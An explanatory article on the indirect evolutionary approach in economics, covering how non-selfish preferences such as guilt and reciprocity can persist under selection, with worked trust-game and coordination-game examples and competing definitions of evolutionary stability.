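# The indirect evolutionary approach: how game theory explains preferences that are not selfish

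## What is the indirect evolutionary approach?

The indirect evolutionary approach is a method economists use to explain where preferences come from. It is based on game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each person's result depends on what others do. Most economic models assume that people already want something, usually more money for themselves, and are used to work out what those people will do. But *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation* (Alger and Weibull, 2018) reviews experimental evidence that people give up money to refuse unfair offers and honour trust that they could profitably betray. A modeller could add fairness or guilt to people's motives, but a modeller who is free to add any motive can explain any behaviour. The indirect evolutionary approach allows only added motives whose holders do well enough materially for the motive to persist.

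In the indirect evolutionary approach, people's preferences determine how they behave. Their behaviour, together with that of the people they meet, determines what they gain in money or offspring. Those gains determine which preferences become more common, and the new mix of preferences changes how people behave. Güth and Kliemt (1998), in *The Indirect Evolutionary Approach*, stress that people need not aim at evolutionary success, because they choose for their own reasons even though their success depends on their choices. They offered the method as a way to combine economists' interest in rational choice with sociologists' interest in emotions and norms.

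The approach avoids circularity by distinguishing two kinds of payoff. The material payoff, which biologists and many economists call fitness, is the objective gain, in money or offspring, that determines how fast a preference type spreads. The subjective payoff is what a person tries to maximise. Economists write it as a utility function, a rule that gives a higher number to whatever the person likes better. Someone who gives ten pounds to a stranger loses ten pounds of material payoff but may still gain in subjective payoff. People with the same utility function belong to the same preference type, and the type whose subjective payoff is its own material payoff is called Homo oeconomicus. Güth and Kliemt (2004), in *The Evolution of Trust(worthiness) in the Net*, illustrate the gap between the two payoffs with German and Japanese companies whose engineers put quality first. The engineers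 were not pursuing profit, and their policy often looked foolish in the short run, but it was profitable in the long run and so kept the companies in business.

"Evolution" can be genetic or cultural here. In genetic evolution, children inherit preferences from their parents, and success means surviving offspring. In cultural evolution, people pass on preferences through upbringing or example, and success means what Alger (2022), in *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, calls cultural offspring. The same mathematics applies to both because economists rarely model either process in detail and instead use the material payoff as the measure of success. A result stated in money therefore applies to genes only to the extent that having more money led to having more surviving children, which most modellers assume.

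Güth and Peleg (2001), in *When will payoff maximization survive?*, set out the procedure in two steps. First, the modeller works out how people would play under every possible combination of preferences. The result is usually a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which nobody, given their own preferences, would gain by changing only their own choice. Second, the modeller calculates the material payoffs from that behaviour and sees which preferences earn more. The word "indirect" refers to this second step, since anger or guilt changes a person's success only through the behaviour it causes. Güth and Peleg think this pure case rather unlikely, because emotions also reduce material success directly (they note that producing adrenaline shortens life), but most applications leave out such effects.

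To find out whether a preference can last, theorists imagine a population in which almost everyone has it (the residents) and a few people have a different one (the mutants). A preference is evolutionarily stable if the residents earn a strictly higher material payoff, on average, than any such mutants as long as the mutants are rare. Whether a preference is stable often depends on what people know about one another. Preferences are visible when the other player knows them, and hidden when people know only how common each type is in the population.

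### A trust game with numbers

Two strangers meet, and a coin toss decides who moves first. The first mover either trusts the second or does not. If she does, the second mover can reward or exploit her. The material payoffs are as follows.

| What happens | First mover earns | Second mover earns |
|---|---|---|
| No trust | 1 | 1 |
| Trust, then reward | 2 | 2 |
| Trust, then exploitation | 0 | 3 |

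If both players are Homo oeconomicus and know it, the second mover will exploit any trust to get 3 instead of 2. The first mover foresees this and withholds trust to get 1 instead of 0. Both end up with 1, although each could have had 2.

Now suppose that exploiting someone makes some second movers feel guilty. Guilt lowers the subjective payoff of exploitation but not the monetary payoff. A second mover with guilt of 1.5 values exploitation at 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, which is less than the 2 she gets from rewarding, so she rewards. With guilt of only 0.5, she still exploits, since 2.5 is more than 2. Behaviour depends only on whether guilt is above or below 1, so two types are enough: guilty types, who never exploit, and exploiters, who always do. Homo oeconomicus is an exploiter.

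When guilt is visible, every first mover trusts only guilty types. Guilty types therefore earn 2 as second movers, while exploiters earn 1. The two types earn the same as first movers, because they meet the same mix of partners and make the same choices. Each person moves second half the time, so guilty types earn half a point more per meeting on average. This lead is the same whether guilt is rare or common, so guilt spreads until everyone has it. This is a commitment effect, in which a type gains because others know its preferences and change how they treat it.

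The result reverses when first movers cannot see who is prone to guilt. A first mover who knows only that a share *q* of the population is prone to guilt expects 2*q* from trusting and 1 from not trusting, so she trusts when *q* is above one half. If 80 per cent are prone to guilt, trusting brings 1.6 on average, so first movers trust everyone. In the second role, exploiters then earn 3 and guilt-prone players earn 2, so guilt declines until only half the population has it.

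Once the share of players who feel guilt falls below one half, first movers stop trusting. Everyone then earns 1 in either role, so neither type has an advantage. But Güth and Kliemt argue in their 2004 article that if first movers occasionally trust by mistake, exploiters earn a little extra each time, and the players who feel guilt slowly die out.

These numbers are a special case of the game that Güth and Kliemt analysed in 1994 and again in 1998. Schliffke (2009) gives the general form in *Personal Relationships and the Evolution of Trust*. Both players get *s* without trust and *r* when the second mover rewards trust. Exploitation gives 0 to the first mover and 1 to the second, with 1 > *r* > *s* > 0. A second mover rewards trust if her guilt exceeds 1 − *r*, and a first mover who cannot see types trusts if the guilty share exceeds *s*/*r*. Setting *s* to one third and *r* to two thirds,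 then multiplying every payoff by three, gives the table above. Multiplying all payoffs by the same positive number doesn't change anyone's choice. The reasoning here assumes an infinitely large population. According to Berninghaus, Güth and Kliemt in *From Teleology to Evolution*, the 1998 article contains a model with a finite one.

Real life falls between full visibility and none. In Schliffke's model of this middle ground, people sometimes meet partners whose type they know, such as relatives or regular customers, and sometimes meet strangers. With the payoffs in the table, guilt takes over the whole population if people know their partner in more than half of their meetings. If they know their partner less often, the share of people who feel guilt settles at 50 per cent. Guilt survives even then because people who feel it still earn a reward when their partner knows their type, while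 strangers trust nobody.

Suppose instead that a first mover can pay 0.2 to learn a stranger's type. Checking is then worthwhile only if between 20 and 80 per cent of the population is prone to guilt. Below that range, checking would rarely find someone to trust. Above it, exploiters are so rare that trusting without checking gives a higher expected payoff. Within the range first movers check, and guilt spreads. Above it they trust blindly, and guilt becomes less common. The population can therefore settle at 80 per cent prone to guilt, with a permanent minority of exploiters. If the share starts below 20 per cent, it drifts to zero through occasional mistakes. The same people with the same technology can thus end up in a largely honest society or in one without trust, depending on the starting share.

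Much also depends on whether people decide each time whether to check if others are honest. In *Co-evolution of Preferences and Information in Simple Games of Trust*, Güth, Kliemt and Peleg (2000) instead treated checking as an inherited trait that becomes more or less common depending on how well it does. Under some payoffs, the shares of honest people and of checkers then circled around a mixed state without ever settling there.

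### Where the idea came from

The idea that competition selects among motives is older than the models. In 1950 the economist Armen Alchian argued that profitable firms would drive out unprofitable ones whatever their managers were trying to do, even if each firm had come by its strategy purely by chance. Milton Friedman raised the same question in 1953, and economists came to defend their usual assumption, that firms behave as if they maximised profit, by arguing that other firms do not survive. Güth and Peleg found that this defence holds only under special conditions. It works in a competitive market, where no seller's success depends on what any one rival does. It can fail when others know a player's motives and adjust to them, as in the trust game with visible guilt.

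In the 1970s, economists began to study how people's motives towards others evolved. Gary Becker argued in 1976 that altruism could survive natural selection, and Jack Hirshleifer brought biological reasoning into economics more widely in 1977 and 1978. Robert Frank asked in 1987 whether a rational person would choose to have a conscience if others could partly detect it. Alger and Weibull count all three as pioneers and trace the underlying logic to Thomas Schelling, who observed in 1960 that a person can gain by being bound to a course of action.

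Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari turned these ideas into a method in a 1992 paper on reciprocity, the disposition to answer kindness with kindness and harm with harm. Answering harm with harm is puzzling because retaliation does not undo the original harm, so a purely selfish person has no reason to retaliate if doing so leaves her worse off. Güth and Yaari let the taste for reciprocity evolve, rather than taking it as given, in a simple game between two players who knew each other's preferences. They found that reciprocity was evolutionarily stable. The mechanism resembles that of visible guilt, in that people treat someone more carefully when they know she will retaliate. Güth (1995), in *An Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Cooperative Behavior by Reciprocal Incentives*, modeled the same disposition under both complete and incomplete information, and found that mutants with a motive to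 reciprocate had greater reproductive success. The 1992 paper showed, in a small setting, that a non-selfish preference can survive selection on material payoffs. It left open how many games this would hold in, and how little players could know about each other's motives before it failed.

Sources disagree about who named the approach. Alger and Weibull credit Güth and Kliemt's 1998 article, while *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2020) credits Güth's 1995 article. The name cannot date from 1998, because working papers by Huck and Oechssler from 1995 and 1996 already had the title of their 1999 article, *The Indirect Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Fair Allocations*. The case for Güth's article is better but not conclusive, since its title and abstract use only the term "evolutionary approach". Güth and Kliemt later used the name as the title of a general statement of the method.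 The name is still in use. *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (2025), a study of cooperation in two-person games, applies it to models "where preferences rather than strategies evolve".

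## How does it differ from models of evolving strategies and of learning?

In models of evolving strategies, which came from biology, each individual inherits a fixed way of playing, and the ways that earn a higher material payoff become more common. In models of individual learning, preferences stay fixed and each person adjusts what she does with experience. The indirect evolutionary approach combines the two, since people inherit goals but learn how to pursue them.

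| | Strategy evolution | Individual learning | Preference evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | How common each inherited way of playing is | One person's choices, and often her beliefs | How common each inherited goal is, and the choices people make in pursuing it |
| How fast | Over generations | Within a lifetime, sometimes within a few rounds | Choices quickly, goals over generations |
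| What counts as success | Material payoff | Subjective payoff | Subjective payoff for choices, material payoff for goals |

Learning models differ in how much thought they ascribe to people. In reinforcement learning, a person repeats whatever has worked for her without asking why. In belief learning, she predicts what others will do from what they have done and chooses her best response. Robson and Robalino (2025) review the laboratory evidence in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*. Ido Erev and Alvin Roth found in 1998 that a simple reinforcement model predicted play better than the assumption that people reach equilibrium at once, and that adding beliefs about other players improved the predictions further.

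### The trust game in all three models

In the trust game from the previous section, a trusted second mover earns 3 by exploiting that trust and 2 by rewarding it. Suppose that 80 per cent of people reward trust and nearly all first movers trust.

Under strategy evolution, "reward" and "trust" are inherited habits. Exploiters earn more than rewarders, so rewarding becomes rarer with each generation, and first movers cannot react. Once fewer than half of second movers reward, people who trust earn less than people who do not. Trust then gradually dies out too, while rewarding continues to decline. In the end nobody trusts, and the remaining rewarders are a minority who no longer lose anything by their habit because they never get the chance to reward.

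Under individual learning, the 80 per cent are people prone to guilt, and their share never changes. A guilt-prone second mover who tries exploiting feels worse than when she rewards, so she goes back to rewarding. A second mover who is not prone to guilt learns to exploit. Exploiters earn more money, but in this model that does not increase their share. First movers find that trusting earns them more on average, and most keep doing it. However, one in 25 first movers will meet exploiters in her first two attempts at trusting. If she then stops trusting, she gets no further evidence that could correct her mistake.

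Preference evolution combines fast learning with slow selection. When guilt is hidden, first movers quickly learn to trust, as in the learning model, while exploiters slowly become more common, as in strategy evolution. Once trusting no longer benefits first movers, they stop within a few rounds rather than over generations. The outcome is the same as in strategy evolution, and *Two-Speed Evolution of Strategies and Preferences In Symmetric Games* (Possajennikov 2004) finds that this is true of hidden preferences in symmetric games generally. When guilt is visible, the outcomes differ, because guilt spreads to everyone.

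A second mover whose guilt is strong enough rewards trust whatever anyone else does, so inheriting that guilt has the same effect as inheriting the habit of rewarding trust. Inheriting a goal therefore differs from inheriting an act only for first movers. Sandholm (1998), in *Preference Evolution, Two-Speed Dynamics, and Rapid Social Change*, makes the general point that strategy evolution is a special case of preference evolution, in which each person has one favourite action, which stays the same whatever others do.

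### Why inherit goals and not actions?

Robson and Robalino give a biological reason for expecting goals to evolve. They compare a person to the manager of a firm, who knows more about daily conditions than the owner does. Where a food is easiest to find varies by place and year, too quickly for a fixed rule about where to look to evolve. A person on the spot can see where the food is. She cannot easily see which mixture of foods is best for her in the long run, but the best mixture has stayed much the same over many generations, so a taste for a varied diet can evolve. Combining inherited tastes with local knowledge therefore works better than relying on either alone.

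The same reasoning explains why people don't simply inherit a wish for many children and learn everything else. They have too few children to learn from. Suppose option A gives two children with probability two thirds, option B gives two with probability one third, and each gives one child otherwise. Someone who tries each once, keeps whichever gave more children and tosses a coin after a tie will settle on B a third of the time. Once settled, she has about 1.56 children on average, while someone born preferring A always chooses A and has 1.67.

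### The two-speed assumption

Nearly all the models assume that learning finishes before the mix of preferences changes. The reason given is that a person can change her behaviour in an afternoon, while the mix changes only as some people die and others grow up. In the general model that Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya published in 2007, people play a Bayesian Nash equilibrium for every possible mix of preferences. This is a Nash equilibrium for players who may not know one another's preferences but have correct beliefs about how common each preference is and how people with it behave.

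Most of these studies examine only whether a given mix of preferences could resist mutants. Sandholm instead followed preferences and behaviour over time. In his model, a large population chooses between two actions, A and B. Each person's subjective payoff is the material payoff plus a personal bias towards one of the actions. People need to know only how many others choose A, not anyone's preferences. As the biases of the more successful group become more common, people adjust their choices immediately, so behaviour stays in equilibrium.

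The results depend on the kind of game. Some games reward the rarer action. In Hawk-Dove, for example, aggressive players do well against peaceful ones and badly against each other. In such games behaviour changes smoothly. If action A earns more, biases towards A spread, but A becomes less attractive as more people choose it, and some people who were nearly indifferent switch to B. The population slowly approaches the equilibrium of the game in material payoffs, and no bias dies out completely.

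In coordination games, where an action's payoff rises with the number of people who choose it, behaviour can change suddenly even when preferences change slowly. Suppose two people who meet each earn 1 if both follow the same convention and 0 if they do not, and that 40 per cent of the population follow convention A. Followers of A earn 0.4 on average and followers of B earn 0.6. A tenth of the population are so attached to A that they would never leave it. Another 30 per cent have a mild bias towards A worth 0.25, and everyone else has no bias. The mildly biased stay with A, because 0.4 + 0.25 is more than 0.6. But because followers of A earn less, they have fewer successors, and their share shrinks a little with each generation. Once it falls below 37.5 per cent, the bias no longer makes up for the lower earnings, so the mildly biased all switch to B and A's share drops to about 9 per cent.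 After that the people devoted to A gradually disappear.

Sandholm's formula covers both cases. Let *L* be the rate at which A's lead over B in material payoff grows with the share choosing A, and let *f* be the density of biases at the point of indifference, which measures how many people are close to indifferent. Behaviour then changes at the speed it would have under strategy evolution divided by 1 − *Lf*. In effect, each person who takes up A leads *Lf* others to follow, who lead (*Lf*)² more, and so on. In the convention game *L* is 2, so if *f* is 0.25, *Lf* is one half and behaviour changes twice as fast as under strategy evolution. As *Lf* approaches 1, the speed grows without limit and behaviour jumps. In games like Hawk-Dove *L* is negative, so each newcomer to A drives others away and change is slower than under strategy evolution. If biases are spread widely enough, *Lf* never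 reaches 1 and even a coordination game has no jumps.

Neither strategy evolution nor learning predicts the jumps on its own, and Sandholm suggested that they might help explain revolutions. The economist Timur Kuran had explained the Iranian revolution of 1978–79 and the collapse of communist governments in Eastern Europe in 1989 as sudden changes in public behaviour after small changes in private preferences. Kuran took those preference changes as given, whereas in Sandholm's model people's own behaviour produces them. Sandholm did not test this explanation against any particular revolution.

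Sandholm also relaxed the assumption that learning is infinitely faster than evolution by limiting how quickly behaviour can change. A high enough limit makes no difference in games like Hawk-Dove. In coordination games, people fall out of equilibrium around the time of the jump and move towards the new convention at the maximum speed, while preferences keep changing. A higher limit shortens this period.

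This applies when learning is much faster than evolution. If the two speeds are close, the usual method has a deeper problem, because it compares types by what they would earn in an equilibrium that people may never reach. Suppose guilt shows in people's faces, but first movers take a generation to learn what the signs mean and trust everyone in the meantime. Exploiters then do better, just as if guilt were hidden. Guilt would recover once first movers had learned, but only if some people still felt it. Close speeds are hard to imagine with genes but easier with culture, where people may copy the attitudes of successful neighbours within a few years. Sandholm also applies his equations to populations in which nobody's preferences change but successful people take part in a growing share of the interactions, which could happen quickly.

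### When people learn the wrong thing

Even if learning is fast, it may not end in correct beliefs. The first mover who gave up on trust after two bad experiences had settled into stable behaviour, but she was wrong about other people. Game theorists call this a self-confirming equilibrium. Each player makes the best choice given her beliefs, and nothing she observes contradicts them, but they may be wrong about moves she never sees.

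Gamba (2011), in *On the Evolution of Preferences*, showed that this weaker requirement can reverse the usual result about hidden altruism. She uses a short centipede game, in which two players take turns to stop or pass, and each pass increases the total payoff. If the first player stops at once, she gets 1 and the second gets 0. If she passes and the second player stops, they get 0 and 2. If both pass, the first player moves again. She can take 3 and leave the other with 1, or pass once more, which gives her 2 and the other 4. If both players are selfish and understand each other, the first player stops at once.

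Players in this model cannot see who is altruistic. Altruists want the largest total, so they always pass, whatever they expect from the other player. Selfish players stop at the first opportunity if they think the other is less than one-third likely to pass. Gamba assumes that selfish players start with such pessimistic beliefs, perhaps because they expect others to behave as they would. Because they stop, they never find out what would have happened if they had passed.

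If a share *q* of the population is altruistic, altruists earn 3*q* on average and selfish players earn 0.5 + *q*. Altruists do better when *q* is above one quarter. At one half, for example, they earn 1.5 and selfish players earn 1. Altruists take over the population if their share starts above a quarter and die out if it starts below. Selfish newcomers in a population of altruists also fail, because they earn 1.5 while the altruists earn 3.

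Altruism survives here because selfish players are too pessimistic about others. A selfish player who knew that she was among altruists would pass, and take 3 at the last move or collect 4 as second player, averaging 3.5, which is more than the altruists get. Gamba acknowledges that selfish types who start with more optimistic beliefs can spread among altruists. She also notes that players might learn the truth by experimenting occasionally, though it is unclear how patient they would have to be.

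People do seem to make this mistake. In *Preferences-dependent Learning in the Centipede Game* (Gamba and Regner, 2019), subjects played a centipede game forty times. When subjects chose their whole plan in advance and saw only the results of their own games, selfish subjects kept stopping too early because they trusted others too little. When subjects also saw statistics on how everybody had played, selfish subjects passed more often and the difference between types disappeared. The experiment supports Gamba's account of the beliefs, but it did not include evolution, since subjects' earnings did not affect how many people of each type there were.

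False beliefs can also help the person who holds them. In *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability* (He and Libgober, 2020), everyone is selfish, and models of the world spread or die out. A model is the set of beliefs a person is willing to consider, and she adopts the belief in that set that best fits her experience. If the truth is outside the set, she can keep learning forever without finding it.

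In one of their examples, two firms each choose how much to produce, and the price falls in proportion to total output. Suppose the price is 12 minus total output and production costs nothing. Firms that understand this produce 4 each, sell at a price of 4 and earn 16. Suppose also that a few owners wrongly believe each extra unit lowers the price by only half as much, and use the prices they see to estimate what the price would be if nobody produced anything. Such an owner produces 6. Her rival, who knows that she holds this belief, cuts output to 3, and the price is 3. The owner concludes that the price starts at 7.5, so her false model predicts a price of 7.5 − 4.5 = 3, which is exactly what she observes. She earns 18, more than the 16 that well-informed owners earn from one another. This is a commitment effect, because the rival cuts output on seeing that the owner will produce a lot.

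So far, a fixed taste for high output would have done just as well. Learning within a model matters when beliefs depend on whom people meet. In another example, two people each choose a small or a large investment, and the small one is always better for the individual, as in a prisoner's dilemma. With numbers that satisfy He and Libgober's conditions, two small investors earn 2 each and two large investors earn 2.5 each. When a small investor meets a large one, the small investor earns 3 and the large one earns 0.5. Some people have a false model that makes them overestimate how much the two investments reinforce each other, and they overestimate it most when they have seen little investment.

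When people with the false model are rare, they mostly meet well-informed people, who invest little. This experience convinces them that a large investment is worthwhile even with a partner who invests little, so they invest a lot and earn 0.5, while the well-informed earn 2 among themselves. When people with the false model are common, they mostly meet each other and invest a lot. They then estimate a lower return on investment, so they still invest a lot with each other but only a little with the well-informed. They earn 2.5, while the well-informed minority earns 2. He and Libgober prove that this kind of reversal cannot happen between two types with fixed preferences, because how one fixed type plays against another doesn't depend on how common each is.

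Unlike Gamba's altruists, the false models in these examples need to be visible. If everyone faced the same game and could see how others played, but could not tell which group an opponent belonged to, people with a correct model would never do worse than people with a false one.

### Learning what other people want

Learning rules can also evolve. Robalino and Robson (2016), in *The Evolution of Strategic Sophistication*, asked why people try to work out what others want when they could repeat what has worked before. In their model, everyone's preferences stay the same, and the share of people using each learning rule changes with the rule's material payoff.

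In the simplest version, a first mover chooses left or right, and a second mover then picks one of the two outcomes on that side. The four outcomes in each round come at random from a set that grows over time. Players in the same role share the same preferences, and each player knows her own but not those of the other role. A reinforcement learner treats each combination of outcomes as a separate game and has to encounter it before she can learn how to play it. A preference learner observes which outcomes second movers prefer. If they have once taken fish when they could have had bread, she expects them to choose fish over bread in any game.

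The preference learner has far less to learn, because 20 outcomes make 160,000 possible games but only 190 pairs of outcomes. Adding the twentieth outcome creates nearly 30,000 new games but only 19 new pairs. Robalino and Robson set the number of rounds before the next outcome arrives equal to the current number of outcomes raised to some power. If the power is 2, players have 400 rounds, which is plenty for learning 19 pairs but far too few for learning nearly 30,000 games.

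They prove that when the power is between 1 and 3, players who learn others' preferences and make the best use of them eventually take over the population of first movers. This holds even if reinforcement learners play perfectly the second time they meet a game, because almost every game they meet is new. It also holds if learning preferences slightly reduces a player's payoff in every game. When the power is below 1, new outcomes arrive too fast for anyone to keep up. When it is above 3, reinforcement learners have already met most of the games, and the reduced payoff from learning preferences may give them the advantage. Dale Stahl had found in 1993 that clever players could not drive out simple players who happened to have the right strategy, but he assumed that the game never changed. No fixed strategy stays right when the games keep changing.

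According to the theorem, play settles into equilibrium in this model only if new situations arrive slowly enough for people to learn about them. A modeller who makes the two-speed assumption, that learning finishes before preferences evolve, is therefore also assuming that the world changes slowly enough for people to keep up.

Erik Kimbrough tested the idea in the laboratory with Robalino and Robson in 2017. Robson and Robalino report that first movers made the equilibrium choice more often as a session went on. Subjects appeared to use second movers' earlier choices between pairs of outcomes, and those who did this well also tended to score well on psychologists' questionnaires about understanding other minds. There was less evidence that subjects also inferred that someone who prefers fish to bread and bread to rice will prefer fish to rice. All second movers had the same monetary incentives,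 so subjects were learning what a whole group wanted, which is easier than learning whether a particular stranger will feel guilty.

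## How is the stability of a preference tested?

To compare residents with mutants, a modeller chooses a material game, the preferences people might have, a rule for who meets whom, and what people know about each other's preferences, then works out how both types play in equilibrium. Many games have several equilibria, and the result can depend on which one people play, so economists have defined stability in different ways.

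### The original test

The biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the evolutionarily stable strategy in 1973, for models of strategy evolution. For two players and uniform random matching, the requirement that residents earn more than rare mutants reduces to a short formula. Write π(*x*, *y*) for the material payoff from playing *x* against *y*. Strategy *x* is evolutionarily stable if, for every other strategy *y*, either

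- π(*x*, *x*) > π(*y*, *x*), or
- π(*x*, *x*) = π(*y*, *x*) and π(*x*, *y*) > π(*y*, *y*).

A rare mutant almost always meets residents, so its success depends mostly on how well it does against them. Its few meetings with other mutants matter only if it does as well against residents as they do against each other.

Suppose two people who meet earn 2 each if both choose A, 1 each if both choose B, and nothing if they choose differently. A is evolutionarily stable, because a mutant who plays B against A-players earns 0 instead of 2. B is evolutionarily stable too, although everyone would earn more if all played A. If a share *ε* of the population plays A, A-players earn 2*ε* on average and B-players earn 1 − *ε*, so A-players earn less until they make up a third of the population.

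There is also an equilibrium in which everyone plays A one third of the time, because A and B then both earn two thirds. This strategy is not evolutionarily stable. Mutants who always play A also earn two thirds against residents, but they earn 2 against each other, while a resident who meets a mutant earns only two thirds.

### The test for preferences

Alger and Weibull apply the same thought experiment to people who inherit goals and adapt their behaviour. They look at equilibria in which everyone of the same type plays the same way. A preference is evolutionarily stable against a mutant type if residents earn strictly more than mutants in every such equilibrium whenever the mutants are rare enough. It is unstable if some mutant type, however rare, earns more than residents in at least one of these equilibria. Since stability depends on all the equilibria and instability on only one, a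 preference can be neither.

Homo oeconomicus is an example in the game with payoffs 2 and 1. If preferences are hidden and 1 per cent of the population are mutants who like A so much that they play it whatever others do, the population has three equilibria.

| What residents do | Residents earn | Mutants earn |
|---|---|---|
| Always play A | 2 | 2 |
| Play A about 32.7 per cent of the time | 0.67 | 0.67 |
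| Always play B | 0.99 | 0.02 |

Homo oeconomicus is not stable, because residents do better than mutants in one equilibrium but only tie in the other two. It is not unstable either. When preferences are hidden, both types face the same mix of choices by their opponents, and Homo oeconomicus chooses whatever earns most against that mix, so no mutant can earn more. In the middle row, residents tie because they adapt. Residents with a fixed one-third strategy lost to mutants who always play A, but residents who adapt can play A slightly less often, which keeps A's total share at one third.

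Ties like these are common, so Alger and Weibull often test a preference only against "behaviourally distinct" types. When everyone else plays as residents do in equilibrium, such a type never chooses anything that a resident could have chosen. This works well in the prisoner's dilemma, where selfish residents always defect. The distinct types cooperate even with defectors and earn less as a result. In the coordination game, however, homo oeconomicus is indifferent between A and B in the one-third equilibrium, so a resident could have done whatever a mutant does there. No mutant is therefore distinct, and homo oeconomicus counts as stable without being tested against any.

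Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya instead test a configuration, meaning the preferences in a population, their shares, and the way each type plays. A configuration is stable if all resident types earn the same and a small group of mutants can neither earn more than the residents nor move the residents' play far from what it was. Mutants who earn the same as the residents may remain in the population.

Tu and Juang (2018) explain in *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations* that the test must allow mutants to earn as much as residents, because if any preference can arise, some mutants will behave exactly as residents do. The test therefore identifies outcomes that can last, but it usually cannot identify a single preference behind them.

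| | Alger and Weibull | Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya |
|---|---|---|
| What they test | A preference | A mix of preferences and a way of playing |
| Equilibria that count | All | Those close to earlier play |
| If mutants tie | The preference is not stable | The configuration can be stable |
| Resident types | One | One or more |

With hidden preferences, a population of Homo oeconomicus that plays A is a stable configuration, and so is one that plays B. The two definitions do not contradict each other here, because one applies to selfishness across all equilibria at once and the other applies to each equilibrium separately.

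### Which equilibrium do people play after mutants arrive?

A further problem arises when preferences are visible, because residents can then play differently with mutants than with one another. Suppose that Homo oeconomicus residents all play A with one another and earn 2. A few mutants who always play A arrive. Residents recognise them and play A with them, but it is also an equilibrium for residents to start playing B with one another. The residents would then earn about 1 and the mutants 2. The mutants seem to win, but only because the residents changed how they play with one another, for no reason connected with the mutants.

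Theorists exclude such cases by considering only focal equilibria, in which residents keep treating each other as they did before. In *Coevolution of deception and preferences*, a configuration is stable if all residents earn the same and mutants earn no more than residents in any focal equilibrium. By this standard, residents who play A are stable, because nobody can earn more than 2. Residents who play B are not, because mutants who always play A earn 2 from everyone while residents earn 1 from each other. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya prove more generally that only efficient outcomes can be stable when preferences are visible. If preferences are hidden, residents cannot tell each other from mutants, so the requirement is instead that their play stays close to what it was.

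Most definitions of stability consider one mutant type at a time, but *Evolutionarily Stable Preferences Against Multiple Mutations in Multi-player Games* (2018) allows several at once. For the residents' preferences to be stable, in every focal equilibrium either at least one mutant type must earn strictly less than every resident type, or everyone must earn the same. A mutant type may therefore earn more than the residents by exploiting other mutants, as long as the exploited mutants earn less than the residents.

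The definition also matters when people have fixed roles, such as buyer and seller. This issue didn't arise in the first section's trust game because a coin toss decided who moved first. Tu and Juang instead draw each player from a separate population with its own preferences. A modeller could then add up the mutants' payoffs across all roles, or use Ross Cressman's 1992 criterion, under which residents are safe if mutants earn less in at least one role. The two criteria are equivalent when people inherit strategies, but Tu and Juang show that when people inherit visible preferences, what is stable depends on the criterion and the number of populations.

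### When nothing is stable

If stability requires residents to earn strictly more than all mutants, and any preference can arise, no preference is stable, because some mutants will always behave just like the residents and earn the same. Allowing ties removes this problem but does not guarantee that a stable configuration exists.

Suppose two people meet at a narrow bridge, and each can push ahead or give way. If one pushes ahead and the other gives way, they earn 3 and 1 respectively. If both do the same thing, they earn nothing. The best strategy they can both use is for each to toss a coin, which earns each 1 on average. If preferences are visible and any preference can arise, only this efficient outcome could be stable, so residents would have to toss coins when they meet each other.

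A resident will toss a coin against another coin-tosser only if she likes both actions equally. She is therefore just as willing to give way every time to a mutant who also tosses a coin. If she does, the mutant earns 1.5 on average, more than the 1 that residents earn from each other. This is an equilibrium as long as the mutant is willing to toss a coin against someone who always gives way. The efficient outcome is therefore not stable, and no other outcome can be stable either.

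Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *The dynamic evolution of preferences*, note that a stable outcome may also not exist in Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya's model when preferences are partly visible. Stable outcomes must be efficient if preferences are visible, and must be Nash equilibria of the material game if preferences are hidden. In a prisoner's dilemma, no outcome is both efficient and a Nash equilibrium.

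### Following the population over time

Heifetz and colleagues object to these tests more broadly, because a preference may resist every rare mutant even though selection would never have made it common. They therefore start with a population that contains every type in a given range, and let more successful types spread at the expense of less successful ones.

To work out how the population evolves, they treat types as moves in a second game, in which each type's payoff is the material payoff it earns against the other. A type that earns less than some other type, whichever type they meet, dies out. Once it is gone, further types may be inferior in the same way and die out in turn. They prove that if this process leaves a single type, the population converges to it.

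One of their examples can be written for two firms, each with a profit per unit of 19 minus its own output minus half the other's. An owner with a bias of *t* believes that the 19 is 19 + *t*, and owners know each other's biases, which range from −10 to 10. Whatever the rival's bias, the most profitable bias is between about 0.84 and 1.20, so owners outside that range die out, including realists, whose bias is 0. Among the remaining owners, the most profitable bias is between about 0.996 and 1.003. Repeating this elimination leaves only owners with a bias of 1, who are slightly too optimistic.

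This method requires a single equilibrium for every pair of types. In the coordination game, two selfish players have three equilibria, so their preferences alone do not determine what they earn. Sandholm avoided the problem by tracking behaviour as well as preferences, so that people's current behaviour determined which equilibrium they moved to. Norman (2004), in *Dynamically Stable Preferences*, solved it by assuming that players see each other's preferences with a little noise.

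In this model, each person has a bias towards one of two actions. In the game with payoffs 2 and 1, suppose that two players are at the point where people switch from A to B. Each thinks the other's signal is equally likely to be on either side of that point, so she expects the other to choose A half the time. A then earns 1 on average and B earns 0.5. The players would therefore switch to B only if their biases towards it added up to at least one point, so unbiased players choose A.

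Every pair of biases now leads to one outcome, so Norman can use replicator dynamics, in which a type grows at a rate equal to the difference between its payoff and the population's average. He finds that in coordination games the biases that lead to the better equilibrium are stable as a group, but those that lead to the worse one are not. In a population biased towards B, mutants biased towards A play A with each other and do at least as well as residents in other meetings.

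The result depends on how people settle on an equilibrium. Instead of noisy signals, Norman (2012), in *Equilibrium selection and the dynamic evolution of preferences*, allowed any mechanism that gives a unique outcome for each pair of preferences. An efficient outcome is still stable if deviating from it always lowers a player's payoff. But whether stable outcomes must be efficient depends on the mechanism.

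Some theorists make no assumption about which equilibrium will occur and look for results that hold in all of them. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026), which studies how moral AI affects the evolution of people's preferences, draws no conclusion about the direction of change when different equilibria favour different types. For some population mixes, though, every equilibrium favours selfish types, so they become more common.

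### Which preferences can arise?

A preference can lose only to mutants the modeller allows. Suppose preferences are visible, and residents in the coordination game are selfish and play B with each other. B survives if the only possible mutants are people who always play B, because they earn 1, the same as residents, but it fails if people who always play A can also arise.

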